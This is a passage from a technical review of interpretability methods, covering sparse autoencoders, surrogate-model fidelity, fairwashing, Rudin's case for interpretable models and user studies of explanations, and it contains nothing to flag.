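| Leaves | 75.2 | 85.0 | 78.6 | 86.1 |
| Kit fox or red fox | 59.9 | 60.0 | 47.0 | 52.2 |

CRAFT helped most where the classifier had a bias to discover. On the leaves, it beat the best heat map by only about one percentage point, and on the foxes its users did little better than guessing. Between 22 and 32 people used CRAFT in each task. The paper lists new participants only for the concept methods, so the figures for the other methods apparently come from an earlier study with the same procedure.

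In a separate test, 36 machine-learning specialists and 37 other people looked for the odd one out among five image pieces, four of which shared a concept. The specialists succeeded 70 per cent of the time and the others 61 per cent, compared with 20 per cent for guessing. When a concept's pieces look unrelated, CRAFT can split it into narrower concepts by taking the tenth of the pieces with the largest amounts of the concept and factorising their activations in an earlier layer. With these narrower concepts, the scores rose to 75 and 67 per cent, though the gain was statistically significant only for the non-specialists. The test shows that people can see what the pieces have in common, but not that the network uses it.

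### Sparse autoencoders

A language model deals with far more than 25 subjects. According to the superposition hypothesis, a layer can represent more features than it has units, because each feature has its own direction in the space of activations and only a few are active at a time. A sparse autoencoder is a small network trained on a layer's activations to find these directions. For an activation vector x, it computes

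z = f(W_enc x + b_enc) and x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec.

The function f turns negative values into zero, so z lists the non-negative amounts of the features. Each column of W_dec is one feature, and x̂ is the reconstruction. As Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) explain in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, the standard loss function is

L = E[‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σⱼ |zⱼ|].

The first term penalises poor reconstruction and the second penalises large amounts, which pushes most of them to zero. A common variant, TopK, instead keeps only the k largest amounts.

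Suppose a layer has two units and the autoencoder has three features, (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). It can reconstruct the activation (0.6, 0.8) exactly from the first two features, with amounts that add up to 1.4, or from the third alone, with an amount of 1. The penalty is lower for the third, even if the network used the first two features and always combined them in these proportions. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) makes the general point that reconstruction alone cannot reliably separate two features that always occur together.

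Sparse autoencoders have much in common with signal separation. Their features correspond to sources, and z corresponds to a column of the mixing matrix. *Archetypal SAE* (Fel, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) expresses K-means clustering, non-negative factorisation and sparse autoencoders as one problem with different constraints.

However, a sparse autoencoder usually has many more features than the layer has units. Korznikov and colleagues, for example, used 73,728 features for a layer of 2,304 units. The uniqueness condition in the previous section cannot apply here, because it requires the number of sources to equal the rank of the data, so any guarantee of uniqueness would have to come from sparsity. The encoder also calculates the amounts for a new case in one step, whereas factorisation has to fit them, which makes the autoencoder practical for hundreds of millions of activations. A more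 basic difference is that the existence of separate features in a network is a hypothesis, whereas the voices at a party exist before anyone separates them.

### Different starts, different features

If a network had one true set of features and the method found it, two autoencoders trained on the same activations should learn the same features. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two TopK autoencoders on a layer of Pythia 160M, a small open language model. Both had 32,768 features and were trained on the same data in the same order. Only their random starting weights differed.

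Paulo and Belrose paired the features to maximise the overall similarity within pairs. They measured similarity by the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 for the same direction and 0 for perpendicular ones. They counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner, with a cosine of at least 0.7, in both the encoder and the decoder. Only 42 per cent of the features were shared, compared with 30 per cent for a larger model, Llama 3 8B, with 131,000 features.

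An unshared feature can still be meaningful. One was active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted its activity well, although its cosine similarity with its partner was only 0.10. Each autoencoder might learn a different subset of a larger set of real features.

The results do not fit the simplest version of that idea, in which every feature on the list is equally easy to find. A feature would then have a 58 per cent chance of being absent from any one other autoencoder, and about a 1 per cent chance (0.58⁸) of being absent from eight others. But when Paulo and Belrose trained nine autoencoders, about 35 per cent of features appeared in only one. Either many real features are very hard to find, or many of those found depend on the random start.

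Agreement also depends on the method. It fell with more features and rose with longer training. Autoencoders trained with the λ penalty agreed more than TopK ones. Earlier studies of smaller autoencoders of this kind had found that over 90 per cent of features were shared. Paulo and Belrose conclude that the features are a useful way to divide up the activations, not a complete list of what the model uses.

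### Tying features to the data

Archetypal autoencoders try to make the features more stable by building them from recorded activations:

D = WA, where each row of W is non-negative and adds up to 1.

Each row of A is one recorded activation vector and each row of D is a feature, so every feature is a weighted average of activations. Convex factorisation imposes nearly the same constraint, except that its weights need not add up to 1. Rescaling a source does not change its direction, so the two methods can produce the same directions.

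With hundreds of millions of activations, W would be too large to train, so Fel and colleagues replace A with 32,000 averages, C, found by K-means. Averages lie further inside the data than the extreme cases, so a relaxed version adds a correction, Λ, that is kept small, giving D = WC + Λ.

The table compares methods on DINOv2, an image network, with 2,000 features each. Stability is the average cosine between matched features from different runs.

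| Method | Variance explained (%) | Stability |
|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder with λ penalty | 83.9 | 0.71 |
| TopK autoencoder | 89.5 | 0.54 |
| Convex factorisation | 55.5 | 0.93 |
| Relaxed archetypal autoencoder | 89.3 | 0.93 |

The relaxed version is as stable as convex factorisation and reconstructs the activations about as well as TopK. Some of this stability may come from how the features are initialised. In the published pseudocode, W starts as the identity matrix, so each feature begins at one of the averages in C. If C is the same in every run, the starting features are too. Repeating the comparison with new averages and random starting weights would show how much the constraint contributes to stability.

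Stable features can also be wrong, as the two-case example in the previous section showed for convex factorisation. Archetypal features without the correction have the same limitation.

Fel and colleagues also tested the method on collages of four objects drawn from sets of nine to 20. They gave each method one feature per object and measured how well the best feature for each object predicted its presence. On DINOv2, accuracy averaged 94.8 per cent for the archetypal autoencoder, 81.4 for TopK and 76.5 for convex factorisation. The two lower scores are not impressive, because always answering "absent" would be right 56 to 80 per cent of the time, depending on the size of the set. Convex factorisation has nearly the same constraint as the archetypal autoencoder but scored lowest of the three, so the constraint alone cannot explain the autoencoder's success.

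### Networks that have learned nothing

Applying a method to a network with random weights shows what the method finds when the network has learned nothing. In this test, CRAFT's concepts for "chain saw" changed drastically and mostly grouped image pieces by colour. Fel and colleagues concluded that CRAFT had passed, but they showed only one class and judged the result by eye.

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) ran a larger test on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained autoencoders on the normal models and on copies with randomised weights. For each of 100 features per autoencoder, a language model wrote a description from examples, then used it to judge whether marked words in other texts activated the feature.

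In the largest model, the scores for the trained and randomised networks overlapped. The gap between them was larger in the small models, and other researchers had found clear differences in one-layer language models and in networks trained on chess. As a control, Heap and colleagues replaced each word's usual input vector in the trained network with fresh random noise, and the scores fell almost to chance.

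A random network can score well because its input already has structure. Each word has its own input vector, and random layers can preserve enough of it for an autoencoder to find a feature that is active on only one word. Such a feature is easy to describe but does not reflect anything the network has learned.

Heap and colleagues did find that trained and randomised networks differed in how widely each feature's activity was spread over different words. The spread grew in later layers of trained networks, while features in randomised networks stayed tied to one or a few words. They stress that autoencoders may well capture something real in trained networks, but a high average description score does not prove it.

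Korznikov and colleagues tested the autoencoders on artificial activations whose true features they knew. Each activation had 100 values and combined about 20 of 3,200 features. When all the features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9 per cent of them, so the problem was solvable. Three other types recovered almost none, although they explained about 67 per cent of the variance. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real data, TopK recovered 43 per cent and the others 7 to 9 per cent. The recovered features were almost exclusively the common ones. A doctor using an autoencoder to find what a network had learned about a rare condition could easily miss it.

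They then trained three kinds of partly random autoencoder on real language models. One had fixed random features, another had a fixed random encoder, and the third kept each feature's cosine similarity with its random starting point at 0.8 or more. These baselines scored close to ordinary autoencoders: 0.87 against 0.90 for descriptions, 0.69 against 0.72 for detecting known concepts with a few features, and 0.73 against 0.72 for targeted changes to the model's output.

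These baselines were still partly trained. When the features were fixed, the encoder could still learn when to use each one. A vector with a cosine of 0.8 to its random starting direction can also have a learned component three quarters as long as its random one. The results therefore show that the usual scores cannot establish that an autoencoder has found the right features, but they do not show that ordinary training adds nothing.

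### Comparison with plain probes

A probe is a simple classifier trained on a network's activations to detect a property of the input, such as whether a sentence is grammatical. If an autoencoder's features match real concepts, a probe that uses them should need fewer examples and be less affected by errors. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues tested this on 113 datasets with the language model Gemma 2 9B in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025).

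For each dataset, they chose the 16 or 128 features whose average values differed most between the two classes and fitted a logistic regression to them. They compared this with five standard methods applied directly to the activations. To imitate a practitioner's choice, they picked the best method on validation data and measured its AUC on separate test data.

With plenty of balanced data, this procedure chose a feature-based probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and having that option slightly lowered the average test score. The option brought no meaningful improvement when data were scarce or one class was rare. In direct comparisons, plain logistic regression did better than feature-based probes when some labels were wrong, and often when the test texts differed from the training texts. One feature detected the phrase "living room" with an AUC of 0.99 in English but only 0.64 after translation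 into French, because it was active on the English words rather than on the idea of a living room.

An earlier study reported a small advantage for feature-based probes that used all the words in a text instead of only the last one. Kantamneni and colleagues found that these probes outperformed plain ones on 19.6 per cent of 60 datasets, but on only 8.7 per cent when the plain probes also used all the words. They acknowledge that another group obtained better results with feature-based probes on safety-related datasets, though only against plain probes limited to a single word.

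Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) give one defence of the method in the title of their paper, *Use sparse autoencoders to discover unknown concepts, not to act on known concepts*, which *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) cites. On this view, the 113 datasets are the wrong test because the researchers already knew what to look for. An expert who wants to learn what a classifier relies on often doesn't know what to look for.

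Kantamneni and colleagues made two such discoveries themselves. In a dataset of human and machine-written texts, a feature for punctuation separated the two well, which led them to notice that the machine-written texts ended in a full stop more often. In a dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, a feature that seemed to detect bad grammar disagreed with many labels, and the labels were often wrong. Plain logistic regression could have led to both findings. But logistic regression gives only one overall direction per task, as they concede, whereas an autoencoder can offer several features to inspect.

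To check the grammar labels, three language models were used to label 1,000 sentences, and their majority vote differed from the original label on a quarter of them. On held-out sentences where the vote and the label differed, the single feature matched the vote more often than logistic regression did. The two were about equally accurate over all the held-out sentences, so the feature must have done worse on the sentences with correct labels.

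## When a close imitation is not a faithful explanation

A surrogate can give the same answer as a classifier for almost every patient and still mislead a doctor about what the classifier depends on. Measuring this agreement, or fidelity, more precisely would not help, because the figure is already correct. Each of the three invented examples below involves 10,000 patients and needs a different check.

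### A surrogate with only one answer

Suppose a classifier predicts death for 300 of 10,000 patients. A surrogate that predicts survival for everyone matches the classifier on the other 9,700, so its fidelity is 97 per cent. But a doctor cannot use the surrogate to find out which patients the classifier predicts will die.

To avoid mistaking high fidelity for a faithful explanation, the analyst can compare every surrogate with the best constant answer. For example, if the constant answer agrees with the classifier on 97 per cent of cases, a surrogate with 98 per cent fidelity removes only one of the three percentage points of disagreement. On a scale where 0 means no better than the constant answer and 1 means perfect agreement, it scores (98 − 97)/(100 − 97) = 0.33. It could get that score by identifying 100 of the 300 predicted deaths and missing the other 200.

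This check takes almost no work, since the analyst only has to count the classifier's answers. But it rules out only surrogates that match the classifier no better than a constant answer does. A surrogate can beat the constant answer by a wide margin and still be wrong about a whole group of patients, or about which variables matter.

### A surrogate that fails on a rare group

Suppose 100 of the patients have had an organ transplant, and a surrogate disagrees with the classifier on all of them but agrees on everyone else. Its fidelity is 99 per cent. If the classifier predicts high risk for 3,000 patients, the best constant answer, low risk for everyone, has a fidelity of 70 per cent, and the surrogate scores 0.97 on the scale above.

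Overall fidelity limits a surrogate's errors less tightly in smaller groups. If a surrogate disagrees with the classifier on a share ε of all cases, it can disagree on up to ε/g of the cases in a group that makes up a share g of the total. With 1 per cent disagreement overall, the limit is 2 per cent for a group that contains half the patients and 10 per cent for a group that contains a tenth of them. For the transplant patients the limit is 100 per cent, so the surrogate could disagree with the classifier on every one of them.

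Measuring fidelity separately for each group reveals the failure, but only if each group has enough cases. If measured fidelity is 90 per cent, its standard error is 3 percentage points for a group of 100 and 9.5 points for a group of ten. The analyst can add artificial patients, but they may combine values that never occur together, as TREPAN's did.

The number of groups is also a problem. Twenty yes-or-no variables give 40 groups defined by a single value and 760 defined by a pair of values. If the analyst tests each of the 760 with a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm, about 38 will look suspicious even when the disagreements are spread evenly. It may be more practical to label every case "agree" or "disagree", grow a classification tree on those labels, and check the groups it finds against new cases. Neither method can find a group that the recorded variables do not identify.

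### A surrogate that uses the wrong variable

Suppose the classifier predicts low risk whenever the record shows a diagnosis of asthma, and high risk otherwise. The surrogate's rule is "if the patient has an inhaler prescription, then low risk". The diagnosis and the prescription match in 9,800 of 10,000 records, so the surrogate has a fidelity of 98 per cent, but the classifier does not use prescriptions. A hospital that relied on the surrogate might check its prescription records carefully and overlook errors in the diagnosis codes.

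The analyst can expose this by changing one variable at a time and rerunning both models. Switching the prescription in every record changes all of the surrogate's answers and none of the classifier's, while switching the diagnosis does the reverse. Fidelity is zero on the 200 records where the columns differ, so a subgroup check would also reveal the problem if the analyst knew to check those records. If the columns matched in every record, the two rules would give the same answers for every real patient, and the analyst would need altered records to tell them apart.

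The test needs one extra run per variable and record, or 600,000 runs for 60 variables and 10,000 patients. This takes little computing time for most classifiers, but the analyst must be allowed to run the classifier on invented inputs. The test can also miss variables that have the same effect on the prediction. If the classifier predicts low risk when either the asthma or the inhaler column is "yes", then for a patient with both, changing one column has no effect, although changing both together would. Sixty variables form 1,770 pairs, so testing every pair takes about 30 times as many runs. Changing one column can also create an unusual record, such as one with an inhaler but no asthma, and the classifier's prediction for that record may reveal little about its predictions for ordinary patients.

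The same mistake was central to a dispute over COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts use in bail and parole decisions. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to the scores, found that the model depended on race, and concluded that COMPAS did too, even after allowing for age and criminal history. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argues that this does not follow, because race is correlated with both age and criminal history and COMPAS seems not to be linear.

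Suppose, for example, that a score depends only on age, falling steeply until 25 and then levelling off. A straight line fitted to this score gives the youngest defendants too low a value. If one racial group has more of these defendants, adding race to the linear model can reduce its error, even though the score ignores race. Rudin claims only that ProPublica's model could not show that COMPAS uses race, and does not claim to have proved that COMPAS ignores it. A score that ignores race can still produce very different results for different racial groups.

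### Explanations that leave out race

In *How do I fool you?*, Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019) deliberately created the opposite error, in which a classifier uses race but its explanation doesn't mention race. They first asked 47 law students which variables a model for bail decisions should use. The students most often wanted to exclude race and gender, and to include previous jail terms and failures to appear in court.

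Lakkaraju and Bastani then used records of about 32,000 defendants to build a classifier that used race and gender, which the students opposed, and ignored the two variables they favoured. It was 83.3 per cent accurate. Because it consisted of if-then rules, the students could also judge the classifier itself. The explanations were rule sets of the same kind, with different variables required or forbidden. Forty-one of the students each saw either the classifier or one of three explanations, and said whether they would trust the underlying model enough to deploy it.

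| What the students saw | Race and gender | Jail terms and missed court dates | Fidelity (%) | Would trust the model (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The classifier | included | left out | 100 | 9.1 |
| Explanation 1 | left out | left out | 97.3 | 70 |
| Explanation 2 | included | included | 98.9 | 10 |
| Explanation 3 | left out | included | 98.2 | 88 |

All three explanations matched the classifier closely, so fidelity cannot account for the differences in trust. The reasons students wrote down mostly concerned whether race and gender appeared in the explanations. The instructions had warned that the explanations showed only correlations, but the students were still misled.

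Each group had about ten students, so 10 per cent is one person. If the groups did not differ, a split of one in ten against nine in ten would occur by chance about once in a thousand times. The gap between 70 and 88 per cent is about two people, too few to show that mentioning the favoured variables raised trust further.

The six remaining students could explore the classifier interactively, for instance by asking how it treated defendants of different races. Only one trusted it, which is close to the result for students who saw the classifier itself, but six people are too few for a firm conclusion.

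### When a misleading explanation must exist

Lakkaraju and Bastani also prove that misleading explanations exist under certain conditions. In their simplest case, two numerical variables are always equal. The classifier tests whether the second variable is at least zero, while the explanation tests whether the first is. The explanation matches the classifier on every case that can occur, so its fidelity is 100 per cent even though it uses the wrong variable.

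A second theorem covers imperfect copies. It uses three quantities, each a share of cases drawn from the same distribution:

- e is the disagreement between the classifier and its best simple explanation, which may mention race.
- r is the disagreement between the classifier and the closest classifier that does not use race.
- a is the extra disagreement that arises if a simple explanation of this second classifier also has to leave out race.

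The best simple explanation of the race-free classifier disagrees with it on at most e + r of the cases, because the original explanation already does that well. Leaving out race raises this to at most e + r + a. The race-free classifier differs from the original on r of the cases. So some simple explanation that leaves out race disagrees with the original classifier on at most

e + 2r + a.

If e and r are both 1 per cent and a is 0.5 per cent, there is an explanation that does not use race and has at least 96.5 per cent fidelity. Users who accept any explanation with fidelity above 95 per cent would accept it.

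The theorem assumes that users judge an explanation only by its fidelity and by which variables it mentions. The students' answers roughly fit that assumption. The value of r will be small if other variables, such as a defendant's postcode, largely reveal race. Misleading explanations are still possible when r is large, because the formula gives only an upper limit on the disagreement. The theorem also does not limit the explanation's error on altered records. Changing race might alter the classifier's answer for many defendants, while the explanation would predict no change for any.

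### Making an unfair classifier look fair

A company facing complaints of discrimination could choose a surrogate because it looks fair. Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues named this practice in *Fairwashing* (2019), and measured unfairness as the difference between two groups' rates of favourable answers.

For example, suppose a bank's classifier approves 40 per cent of men and 30 per cent of women, with equal numbers of each applying. A surrogate that copies the classifier but approves a further 10 per cent of all the women would approve both groups at the same rate, yet disagree with the classifier on only 5 per cent of applicants. If women made up a fifth of applicants, the disagreement would be only 2 per cent. In general, a surrogate that shows no gap must disagree with the classifier on a share of cases at least equal to the gap multiplied by the smaller group's share, so a misleading surrogate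 is easiest to produce when the disadvantaged group is small.

Aïvodji and colleagues wrote a program, LaundryML, that searches for rule lists with a low value of

(1 − β) × disagreement with the classifier + β × unfairness + λ × number of rules.

A larger β gives more weight to looking fair, and a larger λ gives shorter lists. The program produces many lists, and a dishonest company could choose among them. In the tests, each of 12 settings gave 50 lists. Aïvodji and colleagues kept those that were at most half as unfair as the random forest classifier and chose the one with the highest fidelity.

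| Prediction | Groups compared | Forest's unfairness | Rule list's unfairness | Fidelity (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income above $50,000 | men and women | 0.13 | 0.058 | 90.8 |
| Reoffending within two years | by race | 0.17 | 0.080 | 74.8 |

The rule list for reoffending disagrees with the forest on a quarter of cases, so an auditor who asked for its fidelity might well reject it. The rule list for income is more convincing, but an auditing program that ranks variables by their influence put gender second for the forest and last for the list.

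LaundryML can also justify individual decisions. For each woman predicted to have a low income, it searched for a rule list, fitted to similar people, that matched the forest's prediction for her. With β at 0.9, it found a list with no unfairness for every woman tested. This is not very surprising, because a rule that predicts a low income for everyone similar to her matches the forest's prediction and treats men and women alike.

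### Does checking new cases help?

A surrogate tailored to one group of complainants can also imitate the classifier closely on another. Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues (2021), in *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing*, tested this on four datasets, with several types of classifier and four measures of unfairness. Most of the reported surrogates were logistic regressions. Those at most half as unfair as the classifier still had fidelity above 92 per cent for income, 96 per cent for a bank's marketing campaign, 81 per cent for reoffending and 90 per cent for credit card default.

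The surrogates did about as well on people whose data had not been used to fit them. They also worked for other classifiers. On the income data, one surrogate agreed with the neural network it was made for on 95 per cent of cases, and with three other classifiers on 93 to 95 per cent. A company could therefore update its classifier and keep using the old explanation.

The high fidelity figures mean different things for different datasets. For credit default, the classifiers' gap between men and women was only 0.02 to 0.03, so halving it hid little unfairness. For reoffending, the gap between racial groups was 0.24 to 0.28, and fidelity was lowest there. High fidelity and apparent fairness are also easy to combine when a classifier predicts "no" for nearly everyone, as one might for a marketing campaign that few customers respond to. A surrogate that always predicts "no" would match that classifier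 closely and show no gap between groups.

Aïvodji and colleagues conclude that fidelity alone cannot detect fairwashing. They suggest that low fidelity in some subgroups might reveal it, but leave this to future work. It would reveal it in the bank example, because the surrogate matches the classifier for all the men but only 90 per cent of the women. They also calculated how fair or unfair a surrogate could be at each level of fidelity, and found a wider range for income than for reoffending. If surrogates with 95 per cent fidelity can look either fair or unfair, an auditor should not draw conclusions from the one the company presents.

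An auditor who has the classifier's decisions and knows each person's group can measure this kind of unfairness without a surrogate, by calculating the approval rates of 40 and 30 per cent directly. Fairwashing is a danger mainly when the company supplies an explanation but withholds the decisions.

### Simplified models outside the data they were fitted on

A surrogate that closely matches a classifier on last year's patients may match it less well on next year's. If no kind of case becomes more than ρ times as common as before, the rate of disagreement between the two can grow by at most a factor of ρ. With ρ = 3, for example, 2 per cent disagreement could rise to at most 6 per cent. But if the hospital begins to admit a kind of patient that was absent from the old data, no finite ρ applies, and the old fidelity figure can't be used to bound the disagreement.

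Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) tested this on small transformers in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*. They trained the models on 200,000 strings of brackets, such as "([]{})", with 20 types of bracket nested up to ten deep. The models had to predict the closing brackets, which requires finding the last bracket that is still open. Their predictions were perfect for bracket patterns from the training data, almost perfect for new patterns, and right about 75 per cent of the time for deeper nesting than in training.

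Each model finds the right bracket by comparing lists of numbers that represent the positions in the string. Friedman and colleagues simplified these lists by keeping only the few directions in which they varied most, as researchers often do before plotting a network's activations. With four directions, the simplified model gave the same prediction as the original on nearly 100 per cent of strings with familiar patterns. On new patterns, its predictions often differed from the original's, which were still accurate. A researcher who studied only the simplified model would have concluded that the original could not handle new patterns.

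Another simplification made the model take all its information from the highest-scoring position instead of a weighted mixture. The simplified model matched the original well on familiar and new patterns, but was slightly more accurate on deeply nested brackets. A researcher who judged the original by this version would have overestimated how well it handles unfamiliar input, which is more dangerous than underestimating it if people rely on the model.

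Friedman and colleagues think the reduced lists kept coarse information, such as whether a bracket's depth was odd or even, and lost details that mattered only for harder strings. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* gives a simpler example.

In this 2024 paper, a small network learned one easy feature and one hard one. With only the two main directions of its activations, it still identified the easy feature perfectly, but it needed at least four to do better than chance on the hard one.

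Friedman and colleagues repeated the test on models that predict the next character of computer code, training them on Java and testing them on JavaScript, PHP and Go. Simplified models again matched the originals better on Java than on the new languages, though deeper nesting within Java made no visible difference. The gap was largest when the model had to repeat a name from earlier in the code. For such names that the original predicted correctly, simplifying one attention component reduced agreement to 75 per cent in Java and to as little as 61 per cent in a new language.

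A careful analyst would already have been wary of a figure of 75 per cent. The bracket result is more worrying because fidelity on familiar strings was almost perfect there. All these models were small, and Friedman and colleagues simplified only one component at a time. They expect that simplifying several at once might produce larger differences.

A hospital can run a similar test by fitting a surrogate to patients from some wards and measuring its fidelity on patients from another. It doesn't need to wait for patient outcomes, because fidelity compares the surrogate's predictions with the classifier's. The test covers only the kinds of change someone has thought to try.

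### Rudin's case against explaining opaque models

Rudin argues that people who make high-stakes decisions should stop explaining opaque classifiers and use interpretable models instead. Her argument has three main premises:

1. An explanation that is simpler than the classifier must differ from it somewhere, since otherwise it could replace the classifier.
2. Users cannot tell where it differs, so they cannot fully trust either the explanation or the classifier.
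3. An interpretable model of equal accuracy is often available.

A simpler equivalent sometimes exists. A neural network with hundreds of weights might compute only "at least 2 of these 3 findings", and that short rule would then match it on every input. Rudin argues that the hospital should use the rule and discard the network. That is sensible once someone has found the rule and proved it equivalent, but the proof can be extremely hard for a large network.

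Software can also show users where the surrogate differs from the classifier, by running both on each new patient and withholding the explanation when they disagree. With a fidelity of 90 per cent, one in ten patients would get no explanation, but the doctor would know which ones. This check is easy to run, but it does not help when the two models agree for different reasons, as with the asthma diagnosis and the inhaler. Rudin considers this the more important problem. She suggests calling surrogates "summaries of predictions", which would suit the inhaler rule, because the classifier does predict low risk for most patients with inhalers.

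She also thinks simple models are less prone to data-entry errors. COMPAS uses more than 130 items of information, which people enter by hand. If each has a 1 per cent chance of a typing error, 73 per cent of forms (1 − 0.99¹³⁰) will contain at least one. A rule that uses only age and previous offences needs far fewer entries.

### How much accuracy does an interpretable model cost?

Rudin limits her claim about accuracy mainly to tables of meaningful variables, such as medical or credit records. She reports that a list of three rules, based on age, sex and number of previous offences, predicts reoffending about as accurately as COMPAS on data from Broward County, Florida. In a 2018 credit-scoring contest, the organisers asked for an opaque model with an explanation. Rudin's team instead entered an additive model that people could read directly, and she reports no difference in accuracy between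 the two approaches.

She also describes a project to predict failures in New York's electricity grid. The performance of different algorithms varied by at most 1 per cent on a fixed dataset. Being able to read the models helped the team find errors in the data, and correcting these improved the predictions significantly.

Rudin's general explanation is that a finite dataset often allows many different models with nearly the same accuracy. She calls these models the Rashomon set. If the set is large and varied, it probably contains a simple model. The reoffending data fit this idea, since the four types of opaque classifier that Aïvodji and colleagues trained in 2021 all scored 67 or 68 per cent. But Rudin presents the argument as a theory, and it does not guarantee that a simple model exists. The same variety also helps a dishonest company, because many surrogates with nearly equal fidelity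 may include one that looks fair.

The evidence elsewhere is mixed. Arzamasov and colleagues object that accurate interpretable models tend to need large datasets, which are often unavailable, and their small trees performed worse than random forests when both learned from a few hundred cases. Networks also beat ordinary trees on Craven's six problems, but he had chosen those problems because networks did better on them. On one pneumonia dataset, logistic regression performed much worse than the neural network, but the rule learner nearly matched it. A hospital that tried only logistic regression would have concluded that interpretability meant a large loss in performance, while one that tried rules would have found the loss small, if it was willing to read a long rule set.

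Rudin's own comparisons date from 2018 or earlier, so they do not settle how interpretable models compare with newer methods for tabular data. For images, she accepts that deep networks have a large advantage over older methods, but she points to networks that classify a bird by comparing parts of its picture with parts of training pictures. She reports that these were about as accurate as the networks they were built from.

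The accuracy lost by using an interpretable model varies so much that it makes sense to measure it for each problem. Rudin proposes that organisations introducing an opaque model should have to report the accuracy of interpretable alternatives. She also makes a stronger proposal, to forbid opaque models for certain high-stakes decisions if an interpretable model performs equally well. She acknowledges that good interpretable models can take more computing time and expertise to build, and that companies can earn more from a secret model than from three published rules.

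Auditors, courts and journalists usually cannot replace the model they are investigating. If they can run it, they can change one variable at a time and compare its outputs across groups. If they can see only past inputs and scores, as was the case for ProPublica with COMPAS, they may be unable to tell whether a score depends on race or on something correlated with it.

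## What domain experts understand and detect with these methods

Even a faithful explanation does not help a doctor who misreads it, or who reads it correctly but makes the same decision as before. Only studies with people can show whether explanations help, and these studies measure different things.

### Four outcomes

Suppose a doctor has a classifier for pneumonia risk and a list of rules extracted from it. Researchers could ask the doctor any of four questions.

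| Outcome | Question for the doctor | What determines the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the explanation | Which rule applies to this patient? | The rule list |
| Predicting the classifier | What will the classifier predict for this patient? | The classifier's output |
| Noticing mistakes | Is the classifier wrong about this patient? | What happened to the patient |
| Deciding better | Should this patient stay in hospital? | How patients fare after the decision |

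A doctor may understand an explanation but fail to predict the classifier's answers or detect its errors. If a rule list has a fidelity of 90 per cent, a doctor who reads it perfectly will still mispredict the classifier for one patient in ten. Even predicting the classifier every time would not tell the doctor which of its answers were wrong.

Experts can also make better decisions without understanding the classifier. If a doctor alone classifies 80 per cent of patients correctly and the classifier 85 per cent, copying the classifier adds five percentage points, with or without an explanation. To show that the explanation helped, a study needs a control group that sees the classifier's answers but no explanation.

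### Reading tables, trees and rules

*An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule* (2011) compared models presented as decision tables, binary trees, if-then rules and oblique rules, whose conditions combine several variables. Inexperienced users solved problems with them. Decision tables did significantly better on accuracy, response time and confidence, and users also found them easiest to use. Users were less accurate and less confident with larger models.

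A decision table lists combinations of conditions with the answer for each. This one describes the invented classifier that predicts high risk when a patient has at least two of three findings:

| Over 80 | Low blood pressure | Confused | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | either | high |
| yes | no | yes | high |
| yes | no | no | low |
| no | yes | yes | high |
| no | yes | no | low |
| no | no | either | low |

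In a table, each patient matches exactly one row and each finding has its own column. The reader does not have to remember which earlier rules failed to apply, as they would with an ordered list. This may be why tables did well. However, tables grow quickly. Ten yes-or-no findings have 1,024 combinations, and merging rows does not always shorten the table much. Ming and colleagues also note that other research conflicts with the result that tables work best.

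In the 2011 experiment, the table or tree was the whole model, so anyone who read it correctly could also predict the model's answers. With a surrogate of imperfect fidelity, someone can read the surrogate correctly and still predict the model's answers wrongly.

Size is only a rough guide to how easily people understand a model. *What makes classification trees comprehensible* criticises learning programs that use simplicity as the measure of comprehensibility, because this can produce models too simple to be accurate or comprehensible.

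People can also misjudge a rule that is short and clearly written. Kliegr collected nearly 3,000 judgements to test whether cognitive biases affect how people understand learned rules. In one experiment, people judged the plausibility of pairs of rules, and Kliegr found evidence that they paid too little attention to the number of cases behind a rule. For example, a rule that is right for nine of ten patients has the same measured accuracy as one that is right for 900 of 1,000, but the first rule's estimate has a standard error ten times as large.

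More limited evidence suggests that people misunderstand "and". A rule with the conditions "over 80 and confused" covers only patients who are both, but people may read it as covering both groups, as "patients who are over 80 and patients who are confused" does in everyday speech. Kliegr argues that more concise rule sets would reduce many of these biases.

### Predicting a model without catching its mistakes

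A model that people can predict more easily does not necessarily help them catch its errors. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues (2021) showed this in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, a series of experiments in which 3,800 participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a linear model. The model used either two or eight variables, and participants saw either its weights or only its predictions. All versions made almost identical predictions, so any differences in participants' responses came from how the researchers presented the model.

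Participants who saw the weights of the two-variable model were better at predicting its answers. But they did not follow its predictions more closely, and showing people the weights made them worse at noticing and correcting the model's large mistakes. The researchers suggest information overload as the cause, since someone busy working through the weights may overlook that an apartment is unusual. The participants were not property experts, who might have spotted the unusual apartments anyway.

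*Evaluating XAI* compared two kinds of explanation for a system that advised on diabetes self-management. One stated the rule behind the advice, and the other described past situations in which the advice had been right or wrong. Rules helped people identify the factor that decided the advice, but neither kind enabled them to predict the system's behaviour. Both also seemed to persuade people to follow wrong advice, and neither led to better decisions than no explanation.

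People could identify the deciding factor but not predict the system, and these results do not contradict each other. For example, a user might learn from an explanation that the system recommended less insulin today because of planned exercise. The user would still not know what it would recommend tomorrow with the same exercise and a larger meal.

### Who tested the rule displays and trees

The RuleMatrix, VisRuler and RuleExplorer papers report trials of their rule displays with small groups of users. Soguero-Ruiz, Mora-Jiménez and colleagues (2020), in *Visually guided classification trees for analyzing chronic patients*, asked clinicians to build trees themselves. None of the four studies had a control group.

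| Study | Participants | Experts in the subject of the data |
|---|---|---|
| Ming and colleagues, RuleMatrix | 9, including six computer science graduate students | none reported |
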